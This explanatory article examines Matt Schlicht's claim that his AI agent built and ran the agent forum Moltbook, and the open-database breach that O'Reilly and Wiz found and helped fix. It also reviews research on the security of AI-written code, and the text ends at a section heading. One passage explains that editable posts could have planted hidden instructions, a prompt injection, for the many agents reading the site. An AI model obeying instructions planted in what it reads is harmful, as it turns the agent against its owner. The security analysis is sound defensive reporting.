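# Matt Schlicht's claim that an AI agent built and ran Moltbook

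## What did Schlicht say about who built and ran Moltbook?

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic groups, and people can read along. Matt Schlicht, a technology entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026. Schlicht said they had written none of its code, and that their own AI agent had built the site and was running it. Within days, security researchers found that anyone could access the site's database. The claim has since been cited often in arguments about software whose code nobody has read.

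An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions with software tools, such as running commands or posting messages, with little step-by-step direction. Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, the developer Peter Steinberger's open-source software for keeping a personal agent on one's own computer. Such an agent can manage its owner's files and connect to messaging apps like Discord and Signal (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which is where the name "Moltbook" comes from. According to the joining instructions on the site's front page, which the British software developer Simon Willison reproduced, the owner tells the agent to read a file, the agent signs up and sends back a link, and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X. The agent then uses Moltbook through its API,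 an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so it doesn't need web pages.

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what the program should do and accepting the code it writes, often without reading it. Before taking up vibe coding, Schlicht worked on cruder bots, founding Octane AI about ten years ago to make chatbots for Facebook Messenger. Schlicht told the live talk show TBPN that this "didn't work out" because large language models did not exist yet and the bots were "really, really stupid". Octane AI now sells online shops AI agents that run product quizzes and guide customers to products, according to *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

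### The statements in order

Schlicht's best-known statement is a post on X of 30 January 2026, two days after the launch. As quoted in Tech Edition's *Moltbook exposes user credentials after an AI-built platform flaw*, it begins, "I didn't write one line of code for @moltbook." Schlicht wrote of having "a vision for the technical architecture" and said "AI made it a reality". The rest of the post celebrates the "golden ages" and giving AI a place to hang out. It is a boast to followers and omits most technical details, including which tool produced the code and whether anyone checked it. It credits "AI" in general and does not mention Clawd Clawderberg, Schlicht's own OpenClaw agent.

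The post soon circulated in slightly different words. A Reuters report carried by the news site CTech kept "one line of code", while *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of the open database, has "a single line", which doesn't change the meaning. Wiz also presented the post as Schlicht's explanation that they had "vibe-coded" the platform. The post doesn't use that term, but Schlicht did use it on TBPN a few days later.

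Schlicht went much further in an interview with The Verge, which the Lifeboat Foundation excerpts on its website. The interview dates from Moltbook's first days, when the site's counter showed just over 30,000 agents. Moltbook "is run and built by my Clawdbot", he said, using OpenClaw's original name. He added that the agent ran Moltbook's social media account, and that "he powers the code, and he also admins and moderates the site itself". Schlicht was crediting a particular agent with building the site and with several ongoing jobs after it went live. In most later versions of the story, an AI both built Moltbook and kept it going, which is much closer to this interview than to the X post.

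The New York Times also interviewed Schlicht, and Lichtenberg quoted from that interview on 2 February. In the quoted remarks, Schlicht explained why he wanted the agent to have an "ambitious" purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails". Lichtenberg's own summary is that Schlicht watched the agent build Moltbook from scratch, though Lichtenberg added in brackets that it was "following Schlicht's instructions".

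Schlicht gave the longest account in an interview on TBPN, which TBPN Digest (2026) dates to 2 February. One of the hosts asked when Schlicht had written the first prompt or started the first line of code. Schlicht replied that everybody had been talking about Clawdbot, so Schlicht ordered a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to run one on, and then looked for something worthwhile for it to do. After explaining the idea for the forum, Schlicht described building it only briefly: "over the weekend, basically, vibe coded it, and put it out there". The quote has no subject, and "I", "we" or "the agent" would each fit the context.

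Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* tells the same story but credits both Schlicht and his agent with building Moltbook. Schlicht installed OpenClaw on the new machine, named the agent and described to it a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly, and soon "Schlicht and his bot" had a working prototype. Platformer says the work began on Wednesday 28 January, the day of the launch, whereas on TBPN Schlicht mentioned a weekend, presumably the one before.

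### Three claims that the statements mix

Schlicht's statements run together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

The most modest claim is that nobody wrote code by hand. It would be true even if Schlicht had spent the whole build giving instructions, testing the results and asking for fixes, and no matter which AI product had produced the code. Strictly, the X post covers only what Schlicht himself typed. It doesn't rule out a contribution from someone else, though "AI made it a reality" plainly suggests there was none.

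A stronger claim is that Schlicht's own OpenClaw agent, rather than another coding tool, wrote the code. The distinction affects what people take the story to show. Someone who gives a personal agent a goal and gets back a working social network has handed over much more of the job than a programmer who spends a weekend vibe coding a website with a coding assistant. The agent also makes many of the small decisions about how the site should work.

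The last claim is about operations, the work that keeps a live service going, such as fixing faults, answering security reports, moderating and making announcements. An agent or a human staff could do all of this, whether the site was written by people or entirely by AI.

| Statement | Nobody wrote code by hand | Schlicht's own agent wrote it | The agent runs the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| X post, 30 January | Yes, as regards Schlicht | Credits only "AI" | Not mentioned |
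| The Verge interview, first days after launch | Implied | Yes | Yes, with a list of duties |
| TBPN interview, 2 February | Implied by "vibe coded it" | Left open | Partly, as work shared with Schlicht |

The TBPN interview gives less support than the one with The Verge to Schlicht's claim about which program wrote the code. Early in the conversation, Schlicht described working life since the arrival of the GPT models as vibe coding, and named Cursor, Codex and Claude Code as the current tools. All three are AI coding products separate from OpenClaw. Schlicht said that working with them is "what I do every single day", constantly trying out things to build, "and that led to" Moltbook. Schlicht may have meant only that this habit of experimenting led to the idea, not that one of those tools wrote the site. But Schlicht could easily have said at this point that the OpenClaw agent alone had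 written the code, and instead listed other tools without saying who or what built the site.

Schlicht's TBPN interview also complicates the claim that an agent ran Moltbook. Schlicht told the hosts that an agent on the forum had set up a group for reporting bugs in Moltbook, where other agents posted the errors they got when API requests failed. The group had become "a very useful place for us to find bugs", Schlicht said, and "we're able to fix it really quickly". Schlicht did not explain who "we" were. The word could mean Schlicht and Clawd Clawderberg, or Schlicht and other people, and only the first reading fits the claim that an agent maintained the code.

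The two interviews fit together least well on moderation. A TBPN host described an agent that helps with its owner's taxes and then accidentally reveals the owner's income on Moltbook. Schlicht called the matter "super, super, super important" and said they were working on it. He described a future "protection layer" that would check posts before they went up. So if Clawd Clawderberg was already moderating the site, as Schlicht had told The Verge, it was removing or managing posts after they appeared, and nothing yet prevented an agent from publishing its owner's secrets. Schlicht also said they were looking to expand the team, which is hard to reconcile with a site that needed nobody but its agent.

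### What Schlicht claimed as their own part

In the X post, Schlicht took credit for the "vision for the technical architecture", and on TBPN they explained it. They reasoned that a social network for agents should suit agents first, and that an agent "doesn't wanna use a website". It would do better with a file of instructions and a set of API requests that it could send from the command line, so reading the feed, posting and voting all had to work that way. Schlicht presented this decision, which shaped the whole system, as their own thinking. They had also long imagined a game like World of Warcraft in which the player talks to a character who only sometimes listens, and they described Moltbook as "the most dumbed down version" of that.

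Schlicht also did some of the early promotion. Nobody used the site for about three hours after the launch, and Schlicht messaged a friend, Matt Van Horn, who had an OpenClaw agent, begging for a sign-up. When the hosts asked what came next, Schlicht described a plan for a central identity system, modelled on Facebook's login, that would let other companies build services for agents on top of Moltbook. Schlicht said that in the daily work of the site, both "my job" and the agent's job were to give human visitors a better view of what the agents were doing, much as the producers of the television show *Survivor* make sure the cameras are in the right places.

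### Why give the job to an agent?

Schlicht gave much the same explanation in each setting. Schlicht thought OpenClaw was powerful and that other people were using it for dull things. On TBPN, Schlicht said that to-do lists, emails and blog posts were "something really stupid" to ask of "a very smart entity", and that people who wondered what the software was good for had no imagination. Huamani found the same motive in Schlicht's posts on X, along with the wish to give bots somewhere to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind".

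Schlicht decided that the agent's purpose was to be a founder. They named it Clawd Clawderberg, after Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg, and decided that it was "gonna be the founder" of the first social network for AI agents and the most successful bot that had ever existed. By Schlicht's account, this came before the site's design and before any code. Because Schlicht gave the agent the title of founder at the outset, the title is not evidence of the work the agent did later. It does help explain Schlicht's statement to The Verge, which described Clawd Clawderberg as building and running the site, as a founder would be expected to do.

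Schlicht also seems to have cared little whether an agent acted on its own initiative or its owner's. An agent set up the bug-report group, and Schlicht said that maybe a person had told it to and maybe not: "I don't know. I don't really care." When investors asked how to stop humans from influencing what their bots did on Moltbook, he thought the idea "really stupid", because a million bots with no human attachments would be boring to watch. He thought agents would do what their owners asked and sometimes surprise them. Someone who thinks of agents this way could say in good faith that an agent "runs" a website while giving it instructions all day, but engineers would probably take the claim to mean that the human had stepped back.

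Schlicht also had a commercial interest. Lichtenberg mentions the "cynical takeaway" that Moltbook is a fine advertisement for AI agents, which Octane AI sells. That is a reason to want more than Schlicht's word for the bolder claims, but it is little evidence that they are false.

### After the first week

Schlicht did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to CTech's Reuters report, and by 6 February he had not responded to Huamani's request for an interview.

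The claim resurfaced in March 2026, when Meta bought Moltbook and, as Fortune (2026) reported, hired Schlicht and the co-founder Ben Parr. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that Schlicht "has said" that they wrote no code and that Clawd Clawderberg built the platform, which combines the wording of the X post with the substance of the interview with The Verge. The article contains no new quotation from Schlicht on the subject, none from Parr, and no mention of either correcting or backing away from the claim. Its own description, that an AI assistant wrote the code "almost entirely", is slightly more cautious. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* instead reports that Schlicht "built most of it" with help from the assistant.

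## How much of the work did the agent do?

Almost all the evidence that AI wrote Moltbook comes from Schlicht's own statements. Researchers have more independent evidence about how the site operated after the launch, because they could download its posts and compare old copies of its rules. But they could see only what changed on the site, not whether Schlicht, the agent or somebody else changed it.

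### Did anyone write code by hand?

Schlicht's claim to have typed no code is plausible. Any of the coding tools he named on TBPN could have produced a forum with accounts, posts, comments and votes over a weekend, as he described. A skilled programmer could also have written a rough version by hand in two days, so the speed supports the claim but doesn't prove it. Wiz found a database key in the code the site sends to visitors' browsers and said it often sees this in vibe-coded applications, but people who write their own code also expose keys this way.

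The dates don't quite fit together, so the interview is not a precise record of the build. Platformer's starting date, Wednesday 28 January, looks too late. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) downloaded the site's posts, and in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* they describe it growing from a single post in a period that begins on 27 January. Schlicht's weekend, presumably 24 and 25 January, may be too early, because Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot, and Steinberger adopted that name only on 27 January, according to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. Schlicht may have built the site first and named it afterwards, or may have been speaking loosely about the weekend.

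Public code could be better evidence. Programmers usually keep code in a repository, which records each saved change, or commit, with its date and the name of whoever submitted it. A GitHub account called Moltbook has several repositories, including a server program and two versions of the website. The server's documentation describes it as official, but nothing confirms that the account is Schlicht's or that the live site ran this code. A copy of the server repository contains only two commits. Somebody seems to have uploaded the files nearly finished, so the history doesn't show how they were written. Another repository that describes itself as official, a collection of Moltbook instruction files for agents, has six commits and no site code.

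The published server code may also not match the live site. Its documentation gives a limit of 100 requests a minute, but Wiz reported that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because there was no rate limit. Either the live site ran different code or the limit didn't work.

Even a complete commit history would only partly show how much of the work the agent did. A commit records the account that submitted a change, and coding tools commonly submit changes under their owner's account. Some tools add a line crediting themselves, but the owner can turn that off.

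### Was it Schlicht's own agent?

Schlicht is again the only source for the claim that Clawd Clawderberg in particular wrote the code, and his account is less consistent here. He credited the agent when speaking to The Verge but not on TBPN.

Schlicht's claims that his agent built Moltbook and that he vibe coded it could both be true of the same weekend's work. An OpenClaw agent can run commands on its computer, so Clawd Clawderberg could have started Claude Code or Codex, told it what Schlicht wanted and put the results online. But Schlicht did not describe such an arrangement on TBPN, and the simpler possibility is that he used a coding tool directly for some or all of the work and credited the agent.

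Later repetitions of the claim don't add evidence. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), an academic paper on OpenClaw and Moltbook, attributes to Schlicht the statement that his agent built the entire platform without any code written by a human, but includes no independent check.

Schlicht claimed the decision to build the site around an API. Outside researchers Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Form Without Function* that the site works this way. An agent registers with a single API request, then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries it out step by step. The researchers could not observe who thought of this design. But Schlicht was promoting the agent as a founder and had little reason to take credit away from it, so the claim to have made the main design decision is fairly believable. If it is true,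 the agent at most carried out a person's design, which agrees with Lichtenberg's remark that it was following instructions.

### Did the agent run the live site?

Schlicht made his strongest claim about the agent's role in a remark to NBC News. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts* quotes him as saying of the agent, "I have no idea what he's doing." Schlicht said he had simply given it the ability to run the site, "and he's doing it". Taken literally, this means Schlicht can't vouch that the agent is moderating, or moderating well. The remark is also hard to reconcile with the TBPN interview, where he described the work as shared.

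Outsiders can observe moderation more easily than the agent's other duties. Schlicht said that in the site's first days, nothing yet checked posts before they were published. During that time, Platformer found a lot of spam, coordinated manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and no reliable way to tell whether a poster was a bot. An agent may have been deleting posts then, but it did not keep the site free of spam and manipulation.

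Chen and colleagues provide the best measurement of removals. They collected 93,171 posts on 9 February and made a fuller collection a week later, by which time 57,093 of the original posts had disappeared. Of the missing posts, 86.8% contained words typical of spam, mostly from schemes for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Of the 57,113 posts made on 9 February, 89% had gone. The clean-up was large and effective, but it came after the spam had appeared.

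Chen and colleagues credit the deletions to "the platform", which could mean an agent, Schlicht or a new employee. The number of deletions doesn't show which, because so many of the posts were near-copies that one database command with a short list of keywords could have removed most of them. The method also misses anything deleted before 9 February, so it can't be used to check what Schlicht told The Verge about the agent's moderation in the first days after launch.

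Zerhoudi and colleagues give a less flattering picture. In 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March, they found that 10% of posts carried a spam flag. They call the site's moderation mechanisms "functionally inactive", largely because agents rarely policed one another; only 1,084 comments had received a downvote. That phrase does not describe Clawd Clawderberg's work, but they also found leaked passwords and keys that nobody had taken down. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), another study of the site's posts, counted 572 apparent API keys posted by 101 agents. A moderator reading new posts should have caught many of these, and they resemble the accident the TBPN host had asked Schlicht about.

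The site's rules changed often, which suggests that someone was watching the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files that agents follow and measured what happened on the site after each of six changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
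| 8 February | New agents limited to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new group in their first 24 hours | First-day activity fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general group | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
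| About 1 March | A shorter routine, with advice not to post just because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Some of these rules look like direct responses to trouble, such as the ban on cryptocurrency promotion five days after the worst of the spam. At least some new agents got past the limit of three posts on their first day, since the average after 8 February was still 3.57. The puzzle added on 25 February is the closest thing in the files to the checking layer that Schlicht had promised three weeks earlier, but it tests whether the poster can solve a puzzle and doesn't check the post for private information. The archived files show the new wording and its approximate date, but not whether Schlicht wrote a rule, asked the agent to write it, or learned of it afterwards.

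There is less evidence about bug fixing. Platformer also noted that agents had set up a group for reporting Moltbook's bugs, but only Schlicht says that the site's operators read the reports and fixed the faults quickly. The GitHub account called Moltbook includes an assistant, powered by Anthropic's Claude, that answers and labels bug reports. If the account is genuine, AI did some of the routine work, but this assistant appears to be separate software from Clawd Clawderberg, and sorting reports is a much smaller job than repairing a live service.

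### What happened when people reported security problems?

The security reports give the closest view of how Schlicht worked, because they involve other people dealing directly with the site. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, contacted Schlicht about a vulnerability and offered to help fix it. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI," and asked for whatever O'Reilly had. O'Reilly sent some instructions for the AI. A day passed without a further reply, and in that time O'Reilly found a much more serious flaw that left the database open. By the time 404 Media published its report, someone had closed the database and Schlicht had asked O'Reilly to help secure the site.

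This is O'Reilly's account of the exchange, and Schlicht did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. It supports part of Schlicht's story, because Schlicht meant to hand security work to an AI and said so privately to someone who was offering human help. But the report reached the AI through Schlicht, who received the message, decided what to do with it and asked for material to pass on, so the agent was not handling security reports by itself. The later request for help suggests that giving everything to AI had not been enough.

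The day's silence is harder to interpret. Schlicht was getting calls and messages constantly that week, and an AI may have been working on the first problem without anyone telling O'Reilly. But answering people who report faults is part of running a service, and neither Schlicht nor the agent replied to O'Reilly that day.

Wiz got a quicker response. It contacted someone it calls the "Moltbook maintainer" by direct message on X on the evening of 31 January, and the repairs were complete a little over three hours later. SecurityBrief Asia identifies that person as Schlicht. Wiz says it helped with the repairs, which took several rounds. In each round, Wiz found what was still open and the people or programs at Moltbook closed it. This pattern could come from an owner pasting Wiz's messages into a coding tool, a programmer working by hand, or an agent with access to the database. It gives no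 sign that the agent was looking for the remaining holes on its own.

It is also unclear whether Wiz's "maintainer" was Schlicht or the agent. Schlicht had told The Verge that Clawd Clawderberg ran Moltbook's social media account, so a message from that account could have come from the agent, from Schlicht, or from the agent after Schlicht told it what to write.

### Why can't outsiders tell?

An agent acts through its owner's accounts and keys. When the database receives a command to delete a post, it checks whether the sender has permission, and a valid key works equally well for a person and a program. Even if outsiders knew the agent had sent the command, they would not know whether it had identified the spam itself or whether Schlicht had told it to delete everything containing a certain word.

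Researchers have the same difficulty with every account on the site, including Clawd Clawderberg's. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, says it cannot determine whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or simply operated by one, because Moltbook doesn't verify this. None of these studies followed Clawderberg's account or its moderation decisions. The account's posts from the first days would be doubtful evidence anyway, since the open database let strangers post as any agent.

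One user noticed that new posts and votes had stopped at about 00:45 UTC on 1 February. This was probably a side effect of one of that night's repairs. According to Wiz's log, write access was blocked at 00:44, shortly after Wiz discovered that anyone could alter posts. Cryptocurrency posts with huge vote counts and no comments were filling the front page at the time, and the user guessed instead that an AI had locked the site to stop the manipulation. Whether a person or an agent applied the repair remains unknown.

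Three kinds of private records could settle most of this. The live site's full commit history and the prompts given to the coding tools would show when the work was done and how detailed Schlicht's instructions were. Clawd Clawderberg's logs would show whether it acted after a message from Schlicht or on its regular schedule. OpenClaw keeps its data on the owner's machine, so any surviving logs should be on Schlicht's Mac mini. A moderation log would need to list each removal, the account responsible and what prompted it.

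Wiz's log includes the name of a database table, "site_admins", which presumably listed the accounts with administrator powers and might have shown whether the agent had one. Wiz did not publish the table's contents and says it has deleted all the data it accessed.

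## What went wrong with the database, and was AI-written code to blame?

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases for websites and apps. The site's pages included a key that Supabase expects visitors to see, but the rules that should have limited what someone could do with that key were missing, so anyone could get into the database without a stolen password.

### How a public key opened every table

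On a site built with Supabase, the visitor's browser can fetch data straight from the database, so the page's code contains the database's address and a "publishable" key. Anyone can find both by viewing the source. The key identifies the project a request is for, but not the person making it. In *Agents run amok*, an analysis for the login-software company Okta, Kirk (2026) treats publishing the key as the mistake. Wiz disagrees, saying the key is safe to expose as long as the database has the right rules.

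Supabase's *Row Level Security* guide explains that those rules come in two layers. Grants control whether a type of requester, such as a visitor who hasn't signed in, may read, add, change or delete anything in a table. Row Level Security (RLS) then controls which rows the request applies to. Its rules, called policies, work like a condition added to every request, such as "only rows belonging to the person asking". If RLS is on and has no policies, the publishable key gives no access to the table's rows. If RLS is off, only the grants limit access, and in January 2026 Supabase's default settings granted the public full access to each new table in the main part of the database.

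Suppose a lending library keeps a table of three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, with a PIN for each. Someone sends the database a request for the name and PIN in every row, with the library's publishable key attached. The request is the same each time, but the reply depends on the rules:

| Who sends the request | RLS off | RLS on, no policies | RLS on, members may read their own row |
|---|---|---|---|
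| A visitor who hasn't signed in | All three PINs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ben, signed in | All three PINs | Nothing | Ben's PIN |

With RLS off, the visitor could also change Ana's PIN. If RLS were on and no policy allowed changes, the same attempt would match no rows and leave the PIN unchanged.

On Moltbook, the equivalent of the PIN was each agent's API key, the secret string that proves which agent is posting. O'Reilly told 404 Media that the site had either never turned on RLS for its table of agents or had failed to write any policies. According to Supabase's guide, a table with RLS on and no policies is closed, so the second explanation doesn't fit. RLS was probably off, although a badly written policy that let everyone in would have had the same effect.

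### What O'Reilly and Wiz found

O'Reilly found the open table on 31 January, according to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication Keys*. The table listed every agent's API key, the codes for claiming ownership of the agent, and a reference to its owner. Anyone who copied a key could post as that agent. 404 Media confirmed this by using the flaw to update O'Reilly's Moltbook account, with permission. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder with 1.9 million followers on X. The table included the key to Karpathy's agent, which a stranger could have used to publish a cryptocurrency scam under a trusted name.

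Wiz independently found the same fault within minutes of browsing the site as an ordinary visitor. Its researchers requested a few rows from the table of agents and received them, including the keys. They then looked for other tables by requesting names that didn't exist, because the error messages suggested real ones. They got a description of the rest through Supabase's second interface, GraphQL. They counted about 4.75 million exposed records in total.

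Those records included 1.5 million agent API keys and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained keys to other companies' services, including OpenAI's, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

Wiz could change data as well as read it. Its researchers replaced the title and text of a live post with a test message, and anyone else could have done the same to any post on the site. This was arguably worse than the leak, because thousands of agents read Moltbook and a language model may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. Planting such instructions is known as prompt injection, and someone could have done it in a popular post without taking over any account.

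Published counts of the exposed email addresses differ, but they are mostly compatible. Wiz reports 35,000, including 29,631 from people who had signed up early for a planned developer product. Reuters reports the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners". Adding 6,000 to the early sign-ups gives about 35,600, close to Wiz's rounded total. The table of owners had more than 17,000 rows, so most owners seem to have had no address on file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, which is probably the early sign-ups alone, rounded up.

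### Four rounds of repairs

Wiz first contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the exposed table of agents at 22:06. The last of the four fixes came at 01:00 the next morning.

| Time (UTC) | What the repair closed | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 23:29 | Tables of agents, owners and site administrators | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows; editing of posts; three tables that Wiz had not yet found |
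| 00:13 | Private messages, notifications, votes and follows | Editing of posts, which Wiz discovered at 00:31; the same three tables |
| 00:44 | Editing by the public | The three tables, which Wiz found at 00:50 and which held early sign-ups, identity checks and developers' apps |
| 01:00 | The three remaining tables | Nothing that Wiz knew of |

The agents' keys stayed exposed for 83 minutes after Wiz described the problem, and the private messages for just over two hours. Most of the exposed email addresses belonged to people who had signed up early. Their table was fixed in the final round because Wiz hadn't noticed it earlier, and the repair took ten minutes once Wiz did.

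The third repair also locked out Wiz's researchers, so they couldn't restore the post they had altered. Moltbook's team deleted the test message a few hours later.

O'Reilly had also sent Schlicht instructions for securing the table of agents, and BeyondMachines reports that Schlicht confirmed a fix within hours. It isn't clear whether O'Reilly's message or Wiz's led to the first fix. The two commands O'Reilly recommended, one to turn on RLS and one to add a restrictive policy, would have protected the agents' keys but not the nine other tables in Wiz's log, each of which needed its own rules.

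### Did the site go offline and reset its keys?

After the database was closed, anyone who had copied an agent's key could still use it until Moltbook issued a new one.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the breach forced the site offline for about 44 hours. Moltbook had reset every agent's key by the time it restarted on 3 February, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* also describes a temporary shutdown and a forced reset. Wiz and 404 Media don't mention the shutdown or the reset.

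The interruption itself is well supported. Li worked from about 227,000 posts over fourteen days, so a gap of almost two days would be hard to miss. It also fits the observation of the user who saw new posts stop at about 00:45 UTC on 1 February, a minute after Wiz's third repair. Forty-four hours later was the evening of 2 February in UTC and early on 3 February in Beijing, where Li works. "Offline" may be too strong a word, because that user could still see the front page after posting had stopped.

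The evidence for a reset is less direct. Li measured how regularly each agent posted, treating irregular timing as a sign that a person was prompting it. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Agents that check the site every four hours should have begun returning within that time if their old keys still worked, so their scarcity suggests the keys had stopped working. People excited by the news may also have prompted their agents more than usual that day.

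Resetting the keys would have been awkward. O'Reilly pointed out that owners had no login page or password recovery, so cancelling the keys would lock everyone out. According to BeyondMachines, he suggested either letting each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a grace period or emailing new keys to owners. But a thief with an old key could also have exchanged it, and email would have missed most owners if only about 6,000 had given an address.

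### Was vibe coding the cause?

Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that the flaw was a classic byproduct of vibe coding, which is fast but often leads people to "forget the basics of security". In its report, Wiz puts more of the blame on the coding tools, which it says don't yet reason about access controls for the developer, so a person still needs to check the settings. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Nagli also said that Moltbook was built with "zero human touch", but the only evidence Wiz's report gives for this is Schlicht's post on X.

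Wiz sells security products, so it gains when companies worry about flaws like this one. O'Reilly and 404 Media separately confirmed that the database was open. But Wiz doesn't say how often it finds the same flaw in sites that people coded by hand, so its experience can't show that vibe coding makes the flaw more common.

O'Reilly's comments give some reason to doubt that AI-written code was to blame. In an earlier interview with 404 Media about flaws in OpenClaw and its add-ons, O'Reilly said that such mistakes were decades old and that "even seasoned developers overlook this stuff". The remark was not about Moltbook's database, but it could easily apply to a missing access rule. But O'Reilly also warned in the same interview that people new to building software would have to learn security as quickly as they learned to vibe code.

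Part of the disagreement comes from treating the AI's code, Supabase's default settings and the lack of any review as one cause.

If an AI created the tables, as Schlicht's account implies, it probably left out the commands that turn on RLS. In a review of its security work published three weeks before Moltbook's launch, Supabase (2026) said that RLS was on by default for tables made in its dashboard, the web page where customers manage their databases, but not for tables made by sending commands to the database. Moltbook's tables therefore probably came from commands. A coding tool would normally make tables this way, but so would many programmers. Nobody has published the prompts, so it is unknown whether Schlicht asked the AI to protect private data.

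Supabase's defaults made that omission dangerous. On 28 April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be open to its public interface unless someone explicitly granted access. The change was due to become the default for new projects on 30 May and to reach existing ones on 30 October. Supabase explained that when it started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on RLS while doing so, but AI agents now create tables too, often without human review. Under the new default, a tool that didn't turn on RLS would have produced tables that the publishable key couldn't reach.

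The new default does not remove the risk entirely. When a request fails because a grant is missing, the error message includes the command that would add it. Supabase says this lets AI agents correct their own mistakes, but an agent that ran the command on a table without RLS would open that table to the public again.

Supabase says customers are responsible for securing their own applications. Lovable, a service that builds websites from written requests, took the same position in 2025 over a similar RLS problem in sites made with it. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, Lovable disputes the listing, arguing that its customers agree to protect their own data. Those customers may have chosen Lovable because they don't know how to protect it themselves.

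There were also several chances to catch the mistake without reading any code. Before Moltbook launched, Supabase already labelled unprotected tables in its dashboard, emailed project owners about them and offered a "Security Advisor" that scanned for them. Coding tools could run the same scan. Moltbook had been public for only three days when O'Reilly and Wiz found the flaw, so a weekly summary email might not have arrived, but the labels and the scan should have been available from the start. The scan would probably have shown all the unprotected tables at once, yet they were fixed in groups as Wiz found them.

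The lack of an effective check is therefore the best-supported of the three causes. The AI probably made the mistake, but it was a common one that Supabase's settings made easy. Schlicht could have accepted every line the AI wrote and still found the problem by opening the dashboard. O'Reilly similarly told Reuters that the site "exploded before anyone thought to check" its database.

### How secure is AI-written code in general?

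It is hard to tell whether a human programmer would have been less likely to leave the tables open, because few studies compare how often people and AI make such mistakes under the same conditions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C, notes that most security tests of AI code include no matching human-written code for comparison.

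*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more realistic tests. It tested 12 combinations of coding agent and model on 186 feature requests from real open-source projects. SWE-Agent, an open-source coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks but secure code for only 11.8%. Adding hints about the possible vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

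The researchers chose all 186 tasks because a human programmer had originally submitted vulnerable code for them, so the results don't show that people would have done better. They show that AI agents often fail where people have failed before, and that code can pass its ordinary tests and still be unsafe. Moltbook also worked well enough to attract a crowd while its database was open.

Direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written code have had mixed results. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI code was simpler and more repetitive than human code but had more high-severity vulnerabilities. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traced vulnerabilities in existing software and found that people had introduced more than 75% of them. That figure doesn't account for how much code people and AI each wrote, so it could simply mean that people had written most of the code.

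The reported rate of vulnerabilities also depends heavily on what researchers examine. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of the GitHub files they examined, which were labelled as AI-written. Between 16% and 19% of the Python files had one, depending on the AI tool, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript files. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested did far worse, but on tasks chosen because people had already made mistakes on them.

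The study of whole applications is closer to Moltbook's case. An application has many files, so there are many chances for error, and some faults lie in the connections between its parts. For example, a file that requests data from Supabase can be correct even if the database has no access rules.

There is little sign that newer models have solved the problem. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Wessling that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better than older ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), the most recent study, gave six frontier models 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the models had to write a single function, a whole file and a whole repository. Their code usually worked but was rarely secure.

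The prompts in the October test described what the software should do but did not mention the security risk. A person vibe coding a forum over a weekend might prompt a model the same way.

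## What does the episode show about handing software work to AI agents?

Schlicht, O'Reilly and Wiz all welcome software written by AI, but they disagree about what its builder still has to know or do before the public uses it.

### The lessons people drew

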